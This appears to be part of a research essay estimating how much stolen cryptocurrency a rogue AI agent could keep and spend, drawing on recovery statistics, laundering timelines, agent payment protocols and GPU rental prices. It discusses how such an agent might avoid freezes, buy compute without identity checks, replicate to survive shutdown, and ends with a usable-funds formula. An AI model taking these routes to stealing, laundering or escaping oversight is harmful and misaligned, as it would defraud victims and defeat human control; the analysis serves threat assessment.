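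In Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026), frozen and returned money adds up to 16% of the total for 2025. But the frozen money includes $83.9 million from the Nobitex theft, which the attackers destroyed as a symbolic act by sending it to addresses that nobody can spend from. Without that money, the share is 14%, close to SlowMist's 13.2%. The similarity may be partly luck, since Global Ledger's total also includes $524 million of rug pulls, in which a project's own developers take investors' money and disappear. A third company, PeckShield, apparently puts the 2025 share at only 8.3%.

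### Whether recovery is improving

Sypalo and Syrotin conclude that the balance is gradually shifting in favour of defenders, because the share of value returned more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. They do not claim that faster reporting alone caused the increase. The increase is also less impressive than it seems.

The first half of 2025 is a poor baseline because the Bybit theft made up nearly half of the value stolen, and very little of the Bybit money was returned. In the second half of 2025, Global Ledger recorded $124 million returned out of roughly $1 billion stolen, or about 12%. The 10.9% for early 2026 is slightly lower.

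One case may also account for half of the 2026 figure. Returned assets totaled about $143 million, and Sypalo and Syrotin describe the $71 million that Arbitrum's council took from the Kelp DAO thieves as a successful recovery. If they counted that money, all other returned assets amount to about 5.5% of losses. The share of incidents with a recovery rose from 4.2% to 7.1%, but this could easily be chance, since there were only 5 recoveries in the first period and 16 in the second.

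The 2025 figures are just as concentrated, so an average across years like these is a poor guide to the next theft. Three thefts (UPCX, Balancer and Bybit) accounted for 63% of the money returned, and three (Cetus, Nobitex and Bybit) accounted for 83% of the money frozen. The amount frozen fell from $379 million in the first half of the year to $5.8 million in the second, well under 1% of what thieves took in those six months.

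The full-year recovery rate for 2026 will probably be much higher, again because of one case. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) describes the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion linked to the Binance theft. If a court grants it, that case alone will add far more to the total than was recovered from all 224 thefts in the first half of the year.

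Victims can also be compensated while the thieves keep the money. According to Sypalo and Syrotin, Tether provided $127.5 million to compensate Drift's users, but none of it came from the thieves.

### Money that is neither recovered nor spent

Thieves who still have the money haven't necessarily been able to use it. When Global Ledger did its count for 2025, $1.97 billion, or 48.8% of the value stolen that year, had never moved or had stopped moving. Adding the frozen and returned money brings the total to about 65%. Thieves might already have cashed out the remaining 35%, roughly $1.4 billion, though some of it was probably still in mixers or exchange accounts.

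Global Ledger saw $530 million of the year's stolen money, about 13%, reach centralised exchanges. Arrivals fell from $453 million in the first half of the year to $77 million in the second. Global Ledger takes this drop, together with the unspent money, as a sign that thieves are waiting for attention to fade before they cash out.

That reading is plausible, but the same figures would also fit thieves who want to cash out and can't. The difference matters for premise 4, because if half the money is stuck, the controls work much better than the recovery rate suggests, whereas if the thieves are just being patient, the controls have only delayed them. Some thieves may also be holding coins in the hope that the price rises.

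The 48.8% counted as "unspent" can include money that a thief has already moved through several blockchains and then left alone. Global Ledger also says it analysed each half of the year using what was known in that period. If so, the $1.61 billion listed as unspent from the first half may include money that thieves moved later in 2025.

Some stolen money reaches exchanges through a mixer, which makes it harder to count. The US lifted its sanctions on one mixer, Tornado Cash, on 21 March 2025. From the start of that year until then, exchanges received about $278,000 from the mixer, or 0.16% of its withdrawals. In the rest of the year they received $66.7 million, or 4.7%. Eight of these exchanges were among the ten largest by trading volume. Much of this money may have belonged to honest users, but the change suggests that sanctions had closed a route to the off-ramps that has now partly reopened.

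### How quickly the money moves

For each theft, Global Ledger records the time of several events, including the thief's first transfer, the public disclosure, and the first and last deposits at an exchange, a similar company or a mixer. In 2025, thieves made their first transfer an average of 17 hours after the theft, but this average is misleading because a few slow thieves raise it a great deal. In the second half of the year, 58% made their first transfer within 15 minutes, and the fastest took two seconds.

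In about 76% of the year's thefts, the money had moved before the public heard about the theft. Investigators can still trace money that has moved. More seriously, in 19.6% of thefts all the money had reached an exchange or a mixer before disclosure. The exchanges that accepted these deposits had no public warning.

On average, thieves made their first deposit at an exchange or mixer 5.2 days after the theft and their last 9.3 days after it. The second average probably makes laundering look faster than it is. Thieves finished within a month in 50.4% of cases and took longer in another 5.8%. In most of the remaining 44% or so, some of the money had presumably not yet reached an exchange or mixer, so there was no last deposit to include in the average.

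The average time victims took to disclose a theft fell from 37.2 hours in the first half of 2025 to 17.7 hours in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the average gap between disclosure and the first deposit grew from 50.8 to 75.5 hours, giving exchanges an extra day to prepare. Sypalo and Syrotin suggest that earlier publicity may be making thieves more cautious.

Most of that extra day came from the victims, however. If the averages cover the same thefts, the two intervals add up to about 88 hours from theft to first deposit in early 2025 and about 93 hours in early 2026, so thieves waited only about five hours longer. Global Ledger's figures imply an average of roughly 6.6 days for the second half of 2025, so there is no steady trend towards slower laundering.

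A typical exchange therefore has about three days between hearing of a theft and receiving any of the money. That is enough time to label addresses, but the fastest thieves leave far less. In one case from early 2025, all the stolen money reached an exchange or a mixer in under three minutes. An AI agent could presumably do the same if it or its programmers had prepared the route.

### Bybit after eighteen months

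The Bybit theft of February 2025 is the best-documented case of thieves keeping nearly everything. Within days, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that the thieves had spread some of the money across thousands of addresses. The FBI expected them to convert the money to ordinary currency eventually. About 95% of the stolen money, $1.38 billion, went through bridges, by Global Ledger's count.

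In March 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still trace about 89% of the money and had lost track of 8%, and that nearly 4% had been frozen. A month later, he put the traceable share at 69% and the lost share at 28%. The frozen share had barely changed, so most of the traceable money was still out of reach.

Bybit (2026) gave newer totals in August, when it announced a lawsuit against North Korea. It had recovered about $48.4 million, and more than 28 exchanges and custodians were holding about $30.5 million in frozen funds. Those amounts are 3.3% and 2.1% of the $1.46 billion stolen, so nearly 95% was neither recovered nor frozen after a year and a half. Bybit did not update the share that investigators could trace.

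Global Ledger's report on 2025 listed $72.5 million as frozen and $38.4 million as returned. Since then, the returned total has grown by $10 million, while the frozen total has fallen by $42 million. Exchanges may have released some of the frozen money, or the two companies may have valued and counted it differently. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that money frozen soon after a theft will return to the victim.

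Bybit has also obtained a preliminary injunction from a US court barring the unidentified people who hold or move the stolen assets from transferring them. Like the order Binance won in Abu Dhabi, it is likely to be more effective against companies than against thieves. German and Swiss police may have done more to hinder the laundering. German authorities took down eXch, an exchange that had allegedly helped launder the money, and the two countries later disrupted a mixing service, Cryptomixer.io. Both actions came after much of the laundering was done.

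We don't know how much of the missing 95% North Korea has been able to spend. Brokers will have taken a share, and rushed swaps will have lost some value. The thieves had a state's backing, launderers already in place and no fear of extradition, so the Bybit theft is closer to the best result a thief can hope for than to a typical one.

### Returned after talks

Some exploiters give most of the money back. In the first half of 2026, attackers on three projects, Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance, accepted bounties of about 10% and returned the rest, according to Sypalo and Syrotin. These three cases were among the period's 16 recoveries but made up only 1.3% of its thefts.

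Projects usually make bounty offers publicly or in a message attached to a blockchain transaction. They offer to treat the theft as a security test if the attacker returns most of the money by a deadline. In April 2025, SlowMist helped KiloEx, a trading platform, negotiate with its attackers. KiloEx recovered the full $8.44 million within three and a half days under a deal that included a 10% bounty. Loopscale, a lending service, also recovered all its money after assuring its attacker that it would take no legal action if the money arrived in time.

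The largest negotiated return is still Poly Network's. In August 2021, an attacker took about $610 million from its bridge between blockchains. Tether quickly froze $33 million of this in USDT. The attacker claimed to have stolen the money for fun, started returning it the next day, and had given back nearly all the rest within about two weeks. In March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending program. Euler first asked for 90% of the money back, then offered a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest. The attacker returned all the recoverable funds about three weeks after the theft.

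It is hard to tell from outside why any of these people returned the money. Large sums are difficult to launder, and investigators were pursuing both attackers. Global Ledger finds that threats alone are less effective than offers, and that attackers rarely return money in response to either.

Fear of prison probably explains much of a bounty's appeal. A 10% bounty on a $10 million theft is worth $1 million. If laundering would leave a thief with $6 million, accepting the bounty makes sense only for someone who would give up more than $5 million to avoid the risk of prosecution, as many people might. An AI agent that couldn't go to prison and cared only about money should accept only if it expected to keep less than 10% by refusing. Agents would therefore probably return money less often than human exploiters do, unless their developers had trained them to respect other people's property.

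### Seized years later

For more than five years, the Bitfinex theft looked like a complete success. In August 2016, Ilya Lichtenstein broke into the exchange and sent himself about 119,754 bitcoin, worth roughly $71 million at the time. Over the next few years, he and his wife, Heather Morgan, laundered about a fifth of it through mixers, dark-web markets and accounts under false names, and left the rest where it was.

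In February 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized more than 94,000 of the stolen bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion. Investigators had got into Lichtenstein's online storage account and decrypted a file containing the secret keys to the wallet. He and Morgan pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and her to 18 months.

The government recovered almost four-fifths of the stolen coins. A study of recovery rates that ended in 2021 would have counted hardly any of them as recovered. Some of the $1.97 billion that Global Ledger lists as unspent from 2025 could also be recovered later, because a thief who leaves coins untouched risks someone finding the keys.

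Tracing helped investigators find Lichtenstein, but they could seize the coins only because he had made the mistake of storing the keys where a search warrant could reach them. A warrant served on a hosting company might expose an AI agent's key in the same way. The long delay before the seizure also gave Lichtenstein time to spend some of the money. A seizure five years from now would not stop an AI agent from buying computing power this year.

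### Identified, but contested in court

Identifying an exploiter doesn't settle whether they committed a crime. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts at Mango Markets, a decentralised exchange, to take both sides of a large bet on the price of the exchange's token, MNGO. He then bought enough MNGO elsewhere to push the price up sharply and borrowed about $110 million against the unrealised profit, with no intention of repaying it. He soon identified himself online and called what he had done a "highly profitable trading strategy".

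Holders of MNGO voted for a deal under which Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept the rest, roughly 40%. They agreed not to pursue criminal charges, but the deal did not bind prosecutors, who had him arrested that December. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, and the judge threw out the convictions in May 2025. He found that prosecutors had brought two of the charges in the wrong district and had too little evidence for the third, wire fraud, that Eisenberg gave the program false information. Prosecutors can generally refile charges that were brought in the wrong district, but not charges that ended in acquittal, as the wire fraud charge did.

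Prosecutors say that in April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million in 12 seconds from automated trading programs on Ethereum. They allegedly baited the programs into buying certain tokens, then used a flaw in the software that assembles blocks. The flaw let them see and reorder pending trades, which left the programs holding worthless tokens. The defence argued that the brothers had outplayed predatory traders in a market where everyone uses such tactics. In November 2025, the judge declared a mistrial because the jury could not reach a verdict, and prosecutors asked for a retrial.

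Both cases involved disputed exploit profit, and prosecutors had great difficulty getting a conviction to stand even though investigators had named the people responsible. An exchange that leaves such disputes to the courts could therefore wait years for an answer.

These exploiters were also unusually easy to find, or at least to link to their exploits. Eisenberg publicly identified himself, a mistake an AI agent would be less likely to make.

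### How many exploiters are caught

Global Ledger's reports count recovered money but not arrests, charges or convictions, and there seems to be no comparable public count of exploiters police have caught. The closest substitute is the number of thefts attributed to someone. Global Ledger attributes ten of the 255 thefts in 2025 to North Korea, and those ten made up 46.8% of the value stolen that year. In the first half of 2026, four confirmed North Korean thefts made up 45%.

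Measured by value, attribution is therefore quite good, but it rarely leads to an arrest. The United States has indicted several North Korean hackers but cannot arrest them while they stay in North Korea. The public does not know who carried out most of the hundreds of other thefts.

Famous cases give a badly distorted picture of how often exploiters keep the money, because news coverage concentrates on enormous thefts and on thieves who end up in court. Trial reports cover only exploiters whom investigators have already identified, so people who rely on them might conclude that the police usually succeed, while people who read only about North Korea might conclude that they never do.

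The typical theft is much smaller. Three incidents accounted for 63.9% of losses in the first half of 2026, and the other 221 averaged about $2.1 million each. Even if all 16 recoveries came from these smaller thefts, the victims got nothing back in 93% of them. Small thefts from obscure projects probably attract fewer investigators. Sypalo and Syrotin could not reliably classify the victim in 57 of the incidents, many of which seem to have involved small or poorly documented projects.

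These smaller thefts are the best comparison for what AI agents can do in tests. Two-thirds of the period's thefts (150 of 224) were smart contract exploits, with an average loss of $3.5 million. Global Ledger doesn't publish recovery rates by size or method, so we can't tell whether contract exploiters keep the money more or less often than other thieves.

The true recovery rate could be higher than 7%. Some victims may settle without disclosing the theft. Sypalo and Syrotin published their count in late July, when some of the thefts were only weeks old, so it leaves out later returns and seizures. But an incident can count as a recovery even if the victim got back only a small part of the money, as Bybit did.

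### Criminal money in general

Binance Research argues that cryptocurrency is much easier to recover than other criminal money. ChainCatcher's *By 2025, about 11% of illegal cryptocurrency transactions will be seized* (2026) reports Binance Research's claim that authorities seized about 11% of illicit cryptocurrency volume in 2025, around 55 times the rate for other criminal money. That multiple implies a rate of 0.2% for other criminal money. The comparison relies on the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, which puts the share seized worldwide at less than 1%.

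One case accounts for most of the 11%. Caixin Global's *China report says US seized 30 billion in global crypto assets* (2026) describes the forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoin, worth around $15 billion, in a US case against Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. According to ChainCatcher, the multiple falls from 55 to about 10 without this case, which implies a seizure rate of about 2%.

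A separate estimate gives a similar result. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts illicit cryptocurrency flows at $158 billion in 2025. Eleven percent of that is $17.4 billion, and subtracting the Prince Group bitcoin leaves $2.4 billion, or 1.5% of the total. TRM Labs sells tracing tools, and its total may not be the one Binance Research used, but the two results are close enough to suggest an underlying rate near 2%.

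This rate is not unusual for criminal money. In 2016, Europol estimated that authorities in the European Union provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%. Like most such estimates, this depends on a rough guess at how much criminal money exists. Still, the 55-fold advantage claimed for cryptocurrency mostly disappears once we leave out one extraordinary case and compare the remainder with Europol's figure.

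The 11% also combines seizures with freezes. Digital Today reports it as money "seized or frozen", and the supporting evidence includes more than $450 million frozen by the unit that Tether runs with Tron and TRM Labs. Some of that was drug money, but Chainalysis generally leaves traditional drug trafficking out of its illicit totals, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. Counting drug money in the amount seized or frozen but not in the total would make the rate too high. Authorities may also seize money years after the crime, as with Bitfinex, so dividing one year's seizures by the same year's crime doesn't give the chance that a criminal will lose the money.

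Stolen cryptocurrency seems more likely to be frozen or returned than illicit money in general. Estimates for thefts in 2025 range from 8% to 14%, several times the 2% for illicit money overall when Prince Group is excluded. The most likely reason is that thefts, unlike drug payments, usually have a victim who complains. An AI agent that took money without anyone noticing, or earned it from willing customers for something illegal, would probably face a risk closer to 2%.

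## Spending cryptocurrency without converting it to bank money

Nearly half of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 was still unspent when Global Ledger counted it. Human thieves have little use for stolen coins until they convert them to bank money, which they usually need to buy houses and cars. An AI agent might instead want computing power, access to AI models, hosting and human labour. If the sellers accept cryptocurrency, the agent can pay them without using an exchange or a bank, and premise 3 (that its money has to get past a control) may be false.

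Sellers still need bank money. A hosting company that accepts an agent's coins has to pay for electricity and staff, so it will probably sell the coins at an exchange, which will check the company's identity. The money then goes through an off-ramp in the seller's name, possibly after the agent has used what it bought. The only identity check the agent might face is therefore one carried out by the seller.

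### Computing power and model access

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), examines what an agent would need to keep itself running without a human sponsor. The agent's two main purchases would be access to a language model and cloud servers to run its other software. They report that some companies already sell each of these for cryptocurrency, but they don't estimate how much customers buy this way.

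An agent can buy access to a model or rent hardware and run its own copy. If it buys access, it sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. The company keeps control of the model and can close the account. To run its own copy, the agent needs the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights, switch to an open model or keep its account with the company.

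The anti-money-laundering duties described earlier fall on financial intermediaries. A company that sells its own server time doesn't become one just by accepting cryptocurrency, so any duty to identify its customers would have to come from other rules or from its own policy. Sanctions law applies to the company whether or not it has such a duty.

Software depends on a person to buy from many suppliers, even when there is no formal identity check. Circle, which sells payment tools for agents, complains that buying data, computing power or another paid service usually means "a human stopping to open an account". If that person pays by card, the supplier can also rely on the identity check the bank made before issuing it. A supplier that accepts cryptocurrency has no such check to rely on unless it adds its own.

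### Payment systems built for agents

Several companies have designed ways for software to pay without this interruption. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the tracing company TRM Labs, compares four of them. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from shops while talking to an AI assistant. Both are designed for human customers. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, and x402, the most widely adopted of the four, handle payments between machines.

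An x402 purchase starts when an agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast. The server replies with a price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount from its own address and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The protocol doesn't require the buyer's name or a person's approval.

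HTTP has included the 402 "Payment Required" code for decades, but very small payments never caught on. Allen and colleagues attribute this to the effort of deciding whether each article or picture was worth a few cents. That effort may not be an obstacle for software.

Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7 million in all. These totals are weak evidence of how much agents buy, because a company can create payments almost for free. It can fund hundreds of wallets, have them pay an address it controls, and refill them from that address. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that facilitators paid about $355,583 in fees for all 136.7 million payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days.

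Ling and colleagues traced the $44.1 million paid on Base and found that 54% went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group. That leaves at most $20.3 million of genuine trade. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently unconnected buyer to a service in the main public catalogue, so the true figure could be anywhere between those two amounts.

Hodge used different tests and also discarded about half of the value, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of this, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents. The lower figure is just under $10,000 a month. It may be too low, because Hodge's tests treat an address that always pays the same price as a simple script, and some agents probably behave that way.

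Some evidence suggests that the market has become more genuine. Four Pillars cites figures from the data company Artemis showing that artificial activity fell from around 90% of payments in the early days to between 20% and 30% by mid-2026. Ling and colleagues' totals could hide such a change, since they include a burst in November 2025 when three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times. But CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the market also shrank, with monthly volume falling from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. It adds that many wallets still require a person to approve each payment. An agent that held its own secret key could avoid that step.

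*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures for Base. In the 30 days before the paper's August 2026 cutoff, 16,892 buyers made 11.6 million payments totalling $639,049. The average payment was 5.5 cents, and the average buyer spent about $38.

A thief would have trouble spending a large sum in a market this small. The average smart contract exploit in the first half of 2026 took $3.5 million, more than five times what all of these buyers spent in the 30 days. There are also few established sellers. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers in the catalogue for Base, but they led to only 811 distinct payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the offers, only 474 returned a working request for payment.

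### Platforms where agents hire people

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for physical and online tasks. Agents can post tasks through the platform's programming interface, and the platform holds the payment until the work is done. RentAHuman's founder claimed it had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page.

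Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks visible on the platform on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software. Agents may have posted fewer than 99, since people can use those channels too, or more, since an agent using the website through a browser would have looked like a person. The median price was $25 per worker. Only 13 tasks were priced in cryptocurrency, though the listed currency doesn't establish how the customer would have paid.

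The 303 tasks on the platform offered 12,049 places and attracted 50,953 applications, but only 295 places (2.4%) seem to have been filled. (The paper once gives 295 as the number of tasks, which conflicts with its table of task statuses.) In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes trying to find work there and earning nothing.

A later count suggests that agents were still minor customers. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks listed on 31 May. Nearly all were on RentAHuman, and two rival platforms had one listing between them. The platforms labelled 72 of the tasks as coming from an agent or bot, under only 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. Neither study observed payments, so tasks marked as completed may not have been paid.

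Ordinary labour platforms are much larger. Stripe reports that Handshake AI, which hires people to help train AI models, pays out more than $15 million a week through its payment system. These platforms mainly check the identity of workers. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, uses Stripe to verify the professionals it pays. Workers also need a verified account on Human API, a newer platform where agents hire people, according to Crypto News Navigator. Even on RentAHuman, 30.9% of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required proof of the worker's identity. The employer's identity matters mainly when the employer pays, so an agent with only cryptocurrency can't hire on a platform that accepts only cards or bank transfers.

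An agent could also pay a worker directly in cryptocurrency, and RentAHuman profiles include wallet addresses. The worker would then sell the coins through their own verified account. An exchange would have little reason to question a $25 deposit from an established customer. At $25 per task, $100,000 would pay for 4,000 tasks, more than 13 times the number of places filled in the February sample. Finding and supervising that many people would probably be harder than paying them.

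### What the money buys in computing power

The price of computing power determines how useful stolen money would be to an agent. AI models run on specialised chips called GPUs, which suppliers rent out by the hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks 17 GPU models at 75 suppliers and puts the median price of the newest group at $5.45 per GPU-hour in November 2026. This group includes data-centre chips and a cheaper gaming chip, so the median is only a rough guide. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 was $1.60.

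One copy of a large open model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. The B200, one of the newest chips, has 192 gigabytes (Tunguz, 2026). Six B200s could hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and suppliers commonly rent GPUs in servers of eight. A server with eight B200s has 1,536 gigabytes and would cost $43.60 an hour at Sarı's median, or about $382,000 a year.

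A cluster for training a new frontier model is a much bigger purchase. The table uses 100,000 GPUs as a round number, and readers can scale the last column for other sizes.

| Budget | GPU-hours at $5.45 | One copy of the open model (8 GPUs) | Training cluster (100,000 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 18,300 | 96 days | 11 minutes |
| $1 million | 183,000 | 2.6 years | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| $100 million | 18.3 million | 262 copies for a year | 7.6 days |

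A modest theft could therefore keep an agent running for months but would be almost useless for training a frontier model. The $3.5 million from an average contract exploit would pay to run about nine copies for a year. Since one server can usually answer several requests at once, those copies could support more than nine agents. The $38 that the average x402 buyer spent in a month would rent one server for 52 minutes.

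These results depend on the rental price, which has been volatile. Tunguz reports that the price of a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. At the March price, $100,000 would have run one copy for 225 days instead of 96. For the older H100 chip, Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and a median near $3.39. Narahari writes for a company that rents out GPUs, so the company has an interest in the comparison.

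An agent would not necessarily pay more by avoiding the biggest suppliers. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists $5.97 per H100-hour for prepaid blocks of time on Amazon's cloud service, well above Narahari's median, though the two prices are for different kinds of rental.

Buying access to a model can be much cheaper than running one. Qu and colleagues mention MiniMax M2.5, whose developer reports a running cost of about one dollar an hour under certain conditions. At that rate, $100,000 would last more than 11 years. However, somebody else could read the agent's requests and close its account. Running its own copy would remove that risk but cost more than 40 times as much, and the agent would still depend on the company that owned the server.

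### Agents that pay their own running costs

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue over any period covers the costs of model use, paid tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Developers have built agents that try to do this, but there is little evidence that any has succeeded for long.

Circle has published a demonstration agent called Steve. It has a USDC wallet, pays for services through x402 and can earn money, all within limits set by whoever builds it. Bankless describes a more extreme design, the Automaton template from a project called Conway. It monitors its own wallet, spends less when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Both designs show how an agent could manage its money, but neither is evidence that it can earn enough to keep running.

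In Qu and colleagues' review, the agent that came closest to making a profit wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would pay for a week of running a model at one dollar an hour ($168), with $32 left for other expenses. It is less than 3% of the $7,325 needed to rent the eight-GPU server for a week. The review doesn't report the agent's actual costs or whether the income continued.

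Freelance work might pay better, but agents have been poor at completing whole projects. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of real freelance projects, the best agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time. Newer models may do considerably better. Qu and colleagues also note that most tests ignore costs, so an agent that passes could still lose money on the job.

An agent that stole $1 million, however, could run one copy of the open model for more than two and a half years without earning anything. The lack of strong evidence that agents can support themselves is therefore much less reassuring about agents that steal than about honest ones.

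### What can still stop these purchases

Sellers are more likely to ask questions about a large order. The $100 million in the table would rent about 2,100 GPUs for a year, and a supplier asked for that many would probably want a contract with a company it could identify. Suppliers can also be more selective when GPUs are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on large and small cloud companies in spring 2026, when H100 rental prices rose by 40%. An order for a single server gives a supplier much less reason to investigate. The controls are therefore weakest for small purchases, which would be enough to keep an agent running.

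An issuer freeze could discourage sellers from accepting stolen money. According to Hodge, 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, which Circle can freeze. A freeze blocks every USDC token at an address, so a seller who received $200 in stolen USDC could lose access to thousands of dollars from honest customers. Sellers therefore have a reason to check payments against a list of stolen funds, but the check only works if somebody has already traced the money. Hodge adds that agents' payments are too small to trigger most value limits and too numerous for limits on the number of payments.

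The freeze also can't take back computing power the agent has already used. If Circle blocks the seller's address a day after the purchase, the seller bears the loss. Blocking the agent's own address would work better, because the agent could no longer spend the USDC held there. But an agent that kept most of its money in ether and bought USDC only when it needed to pay would have little USDC to freeze at any one time.

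The company that owns the server has the most direct control over an agent. Qu and colleagues note that the company can shut the agent down however much money it has. An agent that pays by the hour would lose little money in a shutdown, but it would stop running unless another copy existed elsewhere. To survive repeated shutdowns, it would have to start new copies faster than hosting companies removed old ones. Installing copies was one of the models' weaker skills in the AI Security Institute's tests.

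A hosting company has to notice a problem before it can act. Alibaba's security staff caught ROME because it was misusing the company's own hardware. A hosting company has much less reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and doesn't use the rented server to attack anyone.

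## Estimating what an AI agent would keep

An AI agent that stole $10 million could probably spend about a third of it within a year. That estimate is based mostly on what has happened to human thieves, so its accuracy depends on how comparable AI agents are to them.

### Which lessons carry over from human thieves

Some thieves return money because they fear prison. The trading platform GMX got about 90% of its money back by offering a bounty, according to Global Ledger. A promise not to prosecute would give an AI agent no reason to return money. Losing these returns would make little difference to the overall recovery rate, though. Without the three bounty deals in the first half of 2026, victims would have recovered money in 5.8% of thefts instead of 7.1%.

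Police need a person to arrest, and they usually find one through the thief's past activity. Old exchange accounts, login records and online storage have all led investigators to human suspects, but an AI agent may have none of these. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that launches a pyramid scheme while running on a decentralised network, and they see no clear way to prosecute anyone or confiscate the money. They may be right about prosecution, but a government can take money without arresting anybody. In the Binance case, the US forfeiture claim targets the stolen USDC even though the thieves are out of reach.

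In other respects an agent is worse off than a human thief. It has no legal identity to open an account with, and brokers have no reason to trust it. It also runs on servers that somebody else can switch off. If a hosting company deletes an agent along with the only copy of its secret key, nobody can ever spend its coins.

An agent may also be better at stealing than at laundering. Marcin Zarakowski, who runs the asset-recovery firm Recoveris, told Global Ledger that less experienced thieves who rely on AI tools often don't know how to launder money efficiently. Published exploit tests don't measure skill at laundering money, so it is unclear whether an agent would launder it better than they do.

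### North Korea as the nearest comparison

North Korea's hackers are the closest human equivalent to an AI agent that nobody can arrest. No compliant bank would knowingly serve them either, but they still quickly laundered most of the money they stole from Bybit. Security Alliance (2025), a cryptocurrency security group, puts the amount at more than $1 billion between February and June 2025.

By September 2025 they had converted all of it to hard currency, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that tracks breaches of sanctions on North Korea. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI, quotes this finding. It can't be literally true, because Bybit still listed about $30 million as frozen in August 2026, but nearly all the rest may have been converted.

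Speed doesn't explain this success. In the thefts that Global Ledger linked to North Korea, the thieves waited an average of 54 minutes before moving any money, while most thieves in the second half of 2025 moved some within 15 minutes.

North Korea's main advantage is its network of people. Chinese launderers pay for the stolen coins up front, minus a fee, and bear the loss if an exchange later freezes the coins. Security Alliance found that the launderers had spread the Bybit money across 11,633 wallets, only 5% of which ever held $1 million or more, so no single freeze could catch much. A launderer might offer an AI agent the same terms, but the agent would still need somebody to receive the payment.

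38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026) describes some of the people who cash out stolen coins for North Korea. Sim Hyon Sop, who represented a North Korean bank, worked with traders in China and Hong Kong to turn the coins into dollars and pay front companies for goods. In Argentina, a Russian national ran a network that converted stolen coins for North Korea and other criminals, until police seized $15 million in cash from him. Governments can arrest or sanction such people even when they can't reach the hackers.

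Money mules are less dependable. Investigators told Owen and També that when they explain to a mule that the client is North Korean, the mule usually wants to stop. Some mules might object less to working for an AI agent, and others more. One exchange employee described customers who sent 50 to 70 messages demanding the release of held funds, often in polished English that a writing tool may have produced. An AI agent would be good at that kind of pressure, but the exchange wanted proof of where the money came from, which the messages didn't provide.

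North Korea has also tried to avoid cashing out. 38 North lists a 2024 contract to sell anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT, and a 2025 plan to buy an armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million. 38 North expects more such deals. Avoiding cashing out would be easier for an AI agent in one respect, because many more companies sell computing power than armoured vehicles.

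North Korea's results are therefore a rough upper limit for what an agent could keep from a very large theft, but a poor guide to smaller thefts. Sypalo and Syrotin put the average confirmed North Korean theft in the first half of 2026 at $150.1 million, and the average for everyone else at $3.29 million.

### The formula

The money an agent can use is what remains after freezes, recoveries, costs and delays:

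usable = S × (1 − f × p) × (1 − r) × (1 − d) × m

- S is the sum the agent takes.
- f is the share of S in tokens that an issuer can freeze.
- p is the share of those tokens that issuers freeze in time.
- r is the share of the remainder that the agent later returns or the authorities seize.
- d is the share of what is then left that goes on discounts and fees.
- m is the share of the rest that the agent can spend within the period, here one year.

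Suppose an agent steals $10 million, with f = 0.6, p = 0.2, r = 0.07, d = 0.15 and m = 0.5. Issuers freeze $1.2 million, which leaves $8.8 million. Returns and seizures reduce that to $8.18 million, and discounts and fees reduce it further to $6.96 million. The agent can spend half of this, about $3.5 million, within the year.

This is an average over many possible thefts, and a single theft could turn out very differently. If p = 0.2 means a one-in-five chance that issuers freeze all the freezable tokens, the agent would usually keep about $4.0 million and occasionally $1.6 million.

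The inputs also affect one another. A thief who sells tokens in a hurry to avoid a freeze lowers p but raises d. A thief who waits for attention to fade lowers m.

### The evidence for each input

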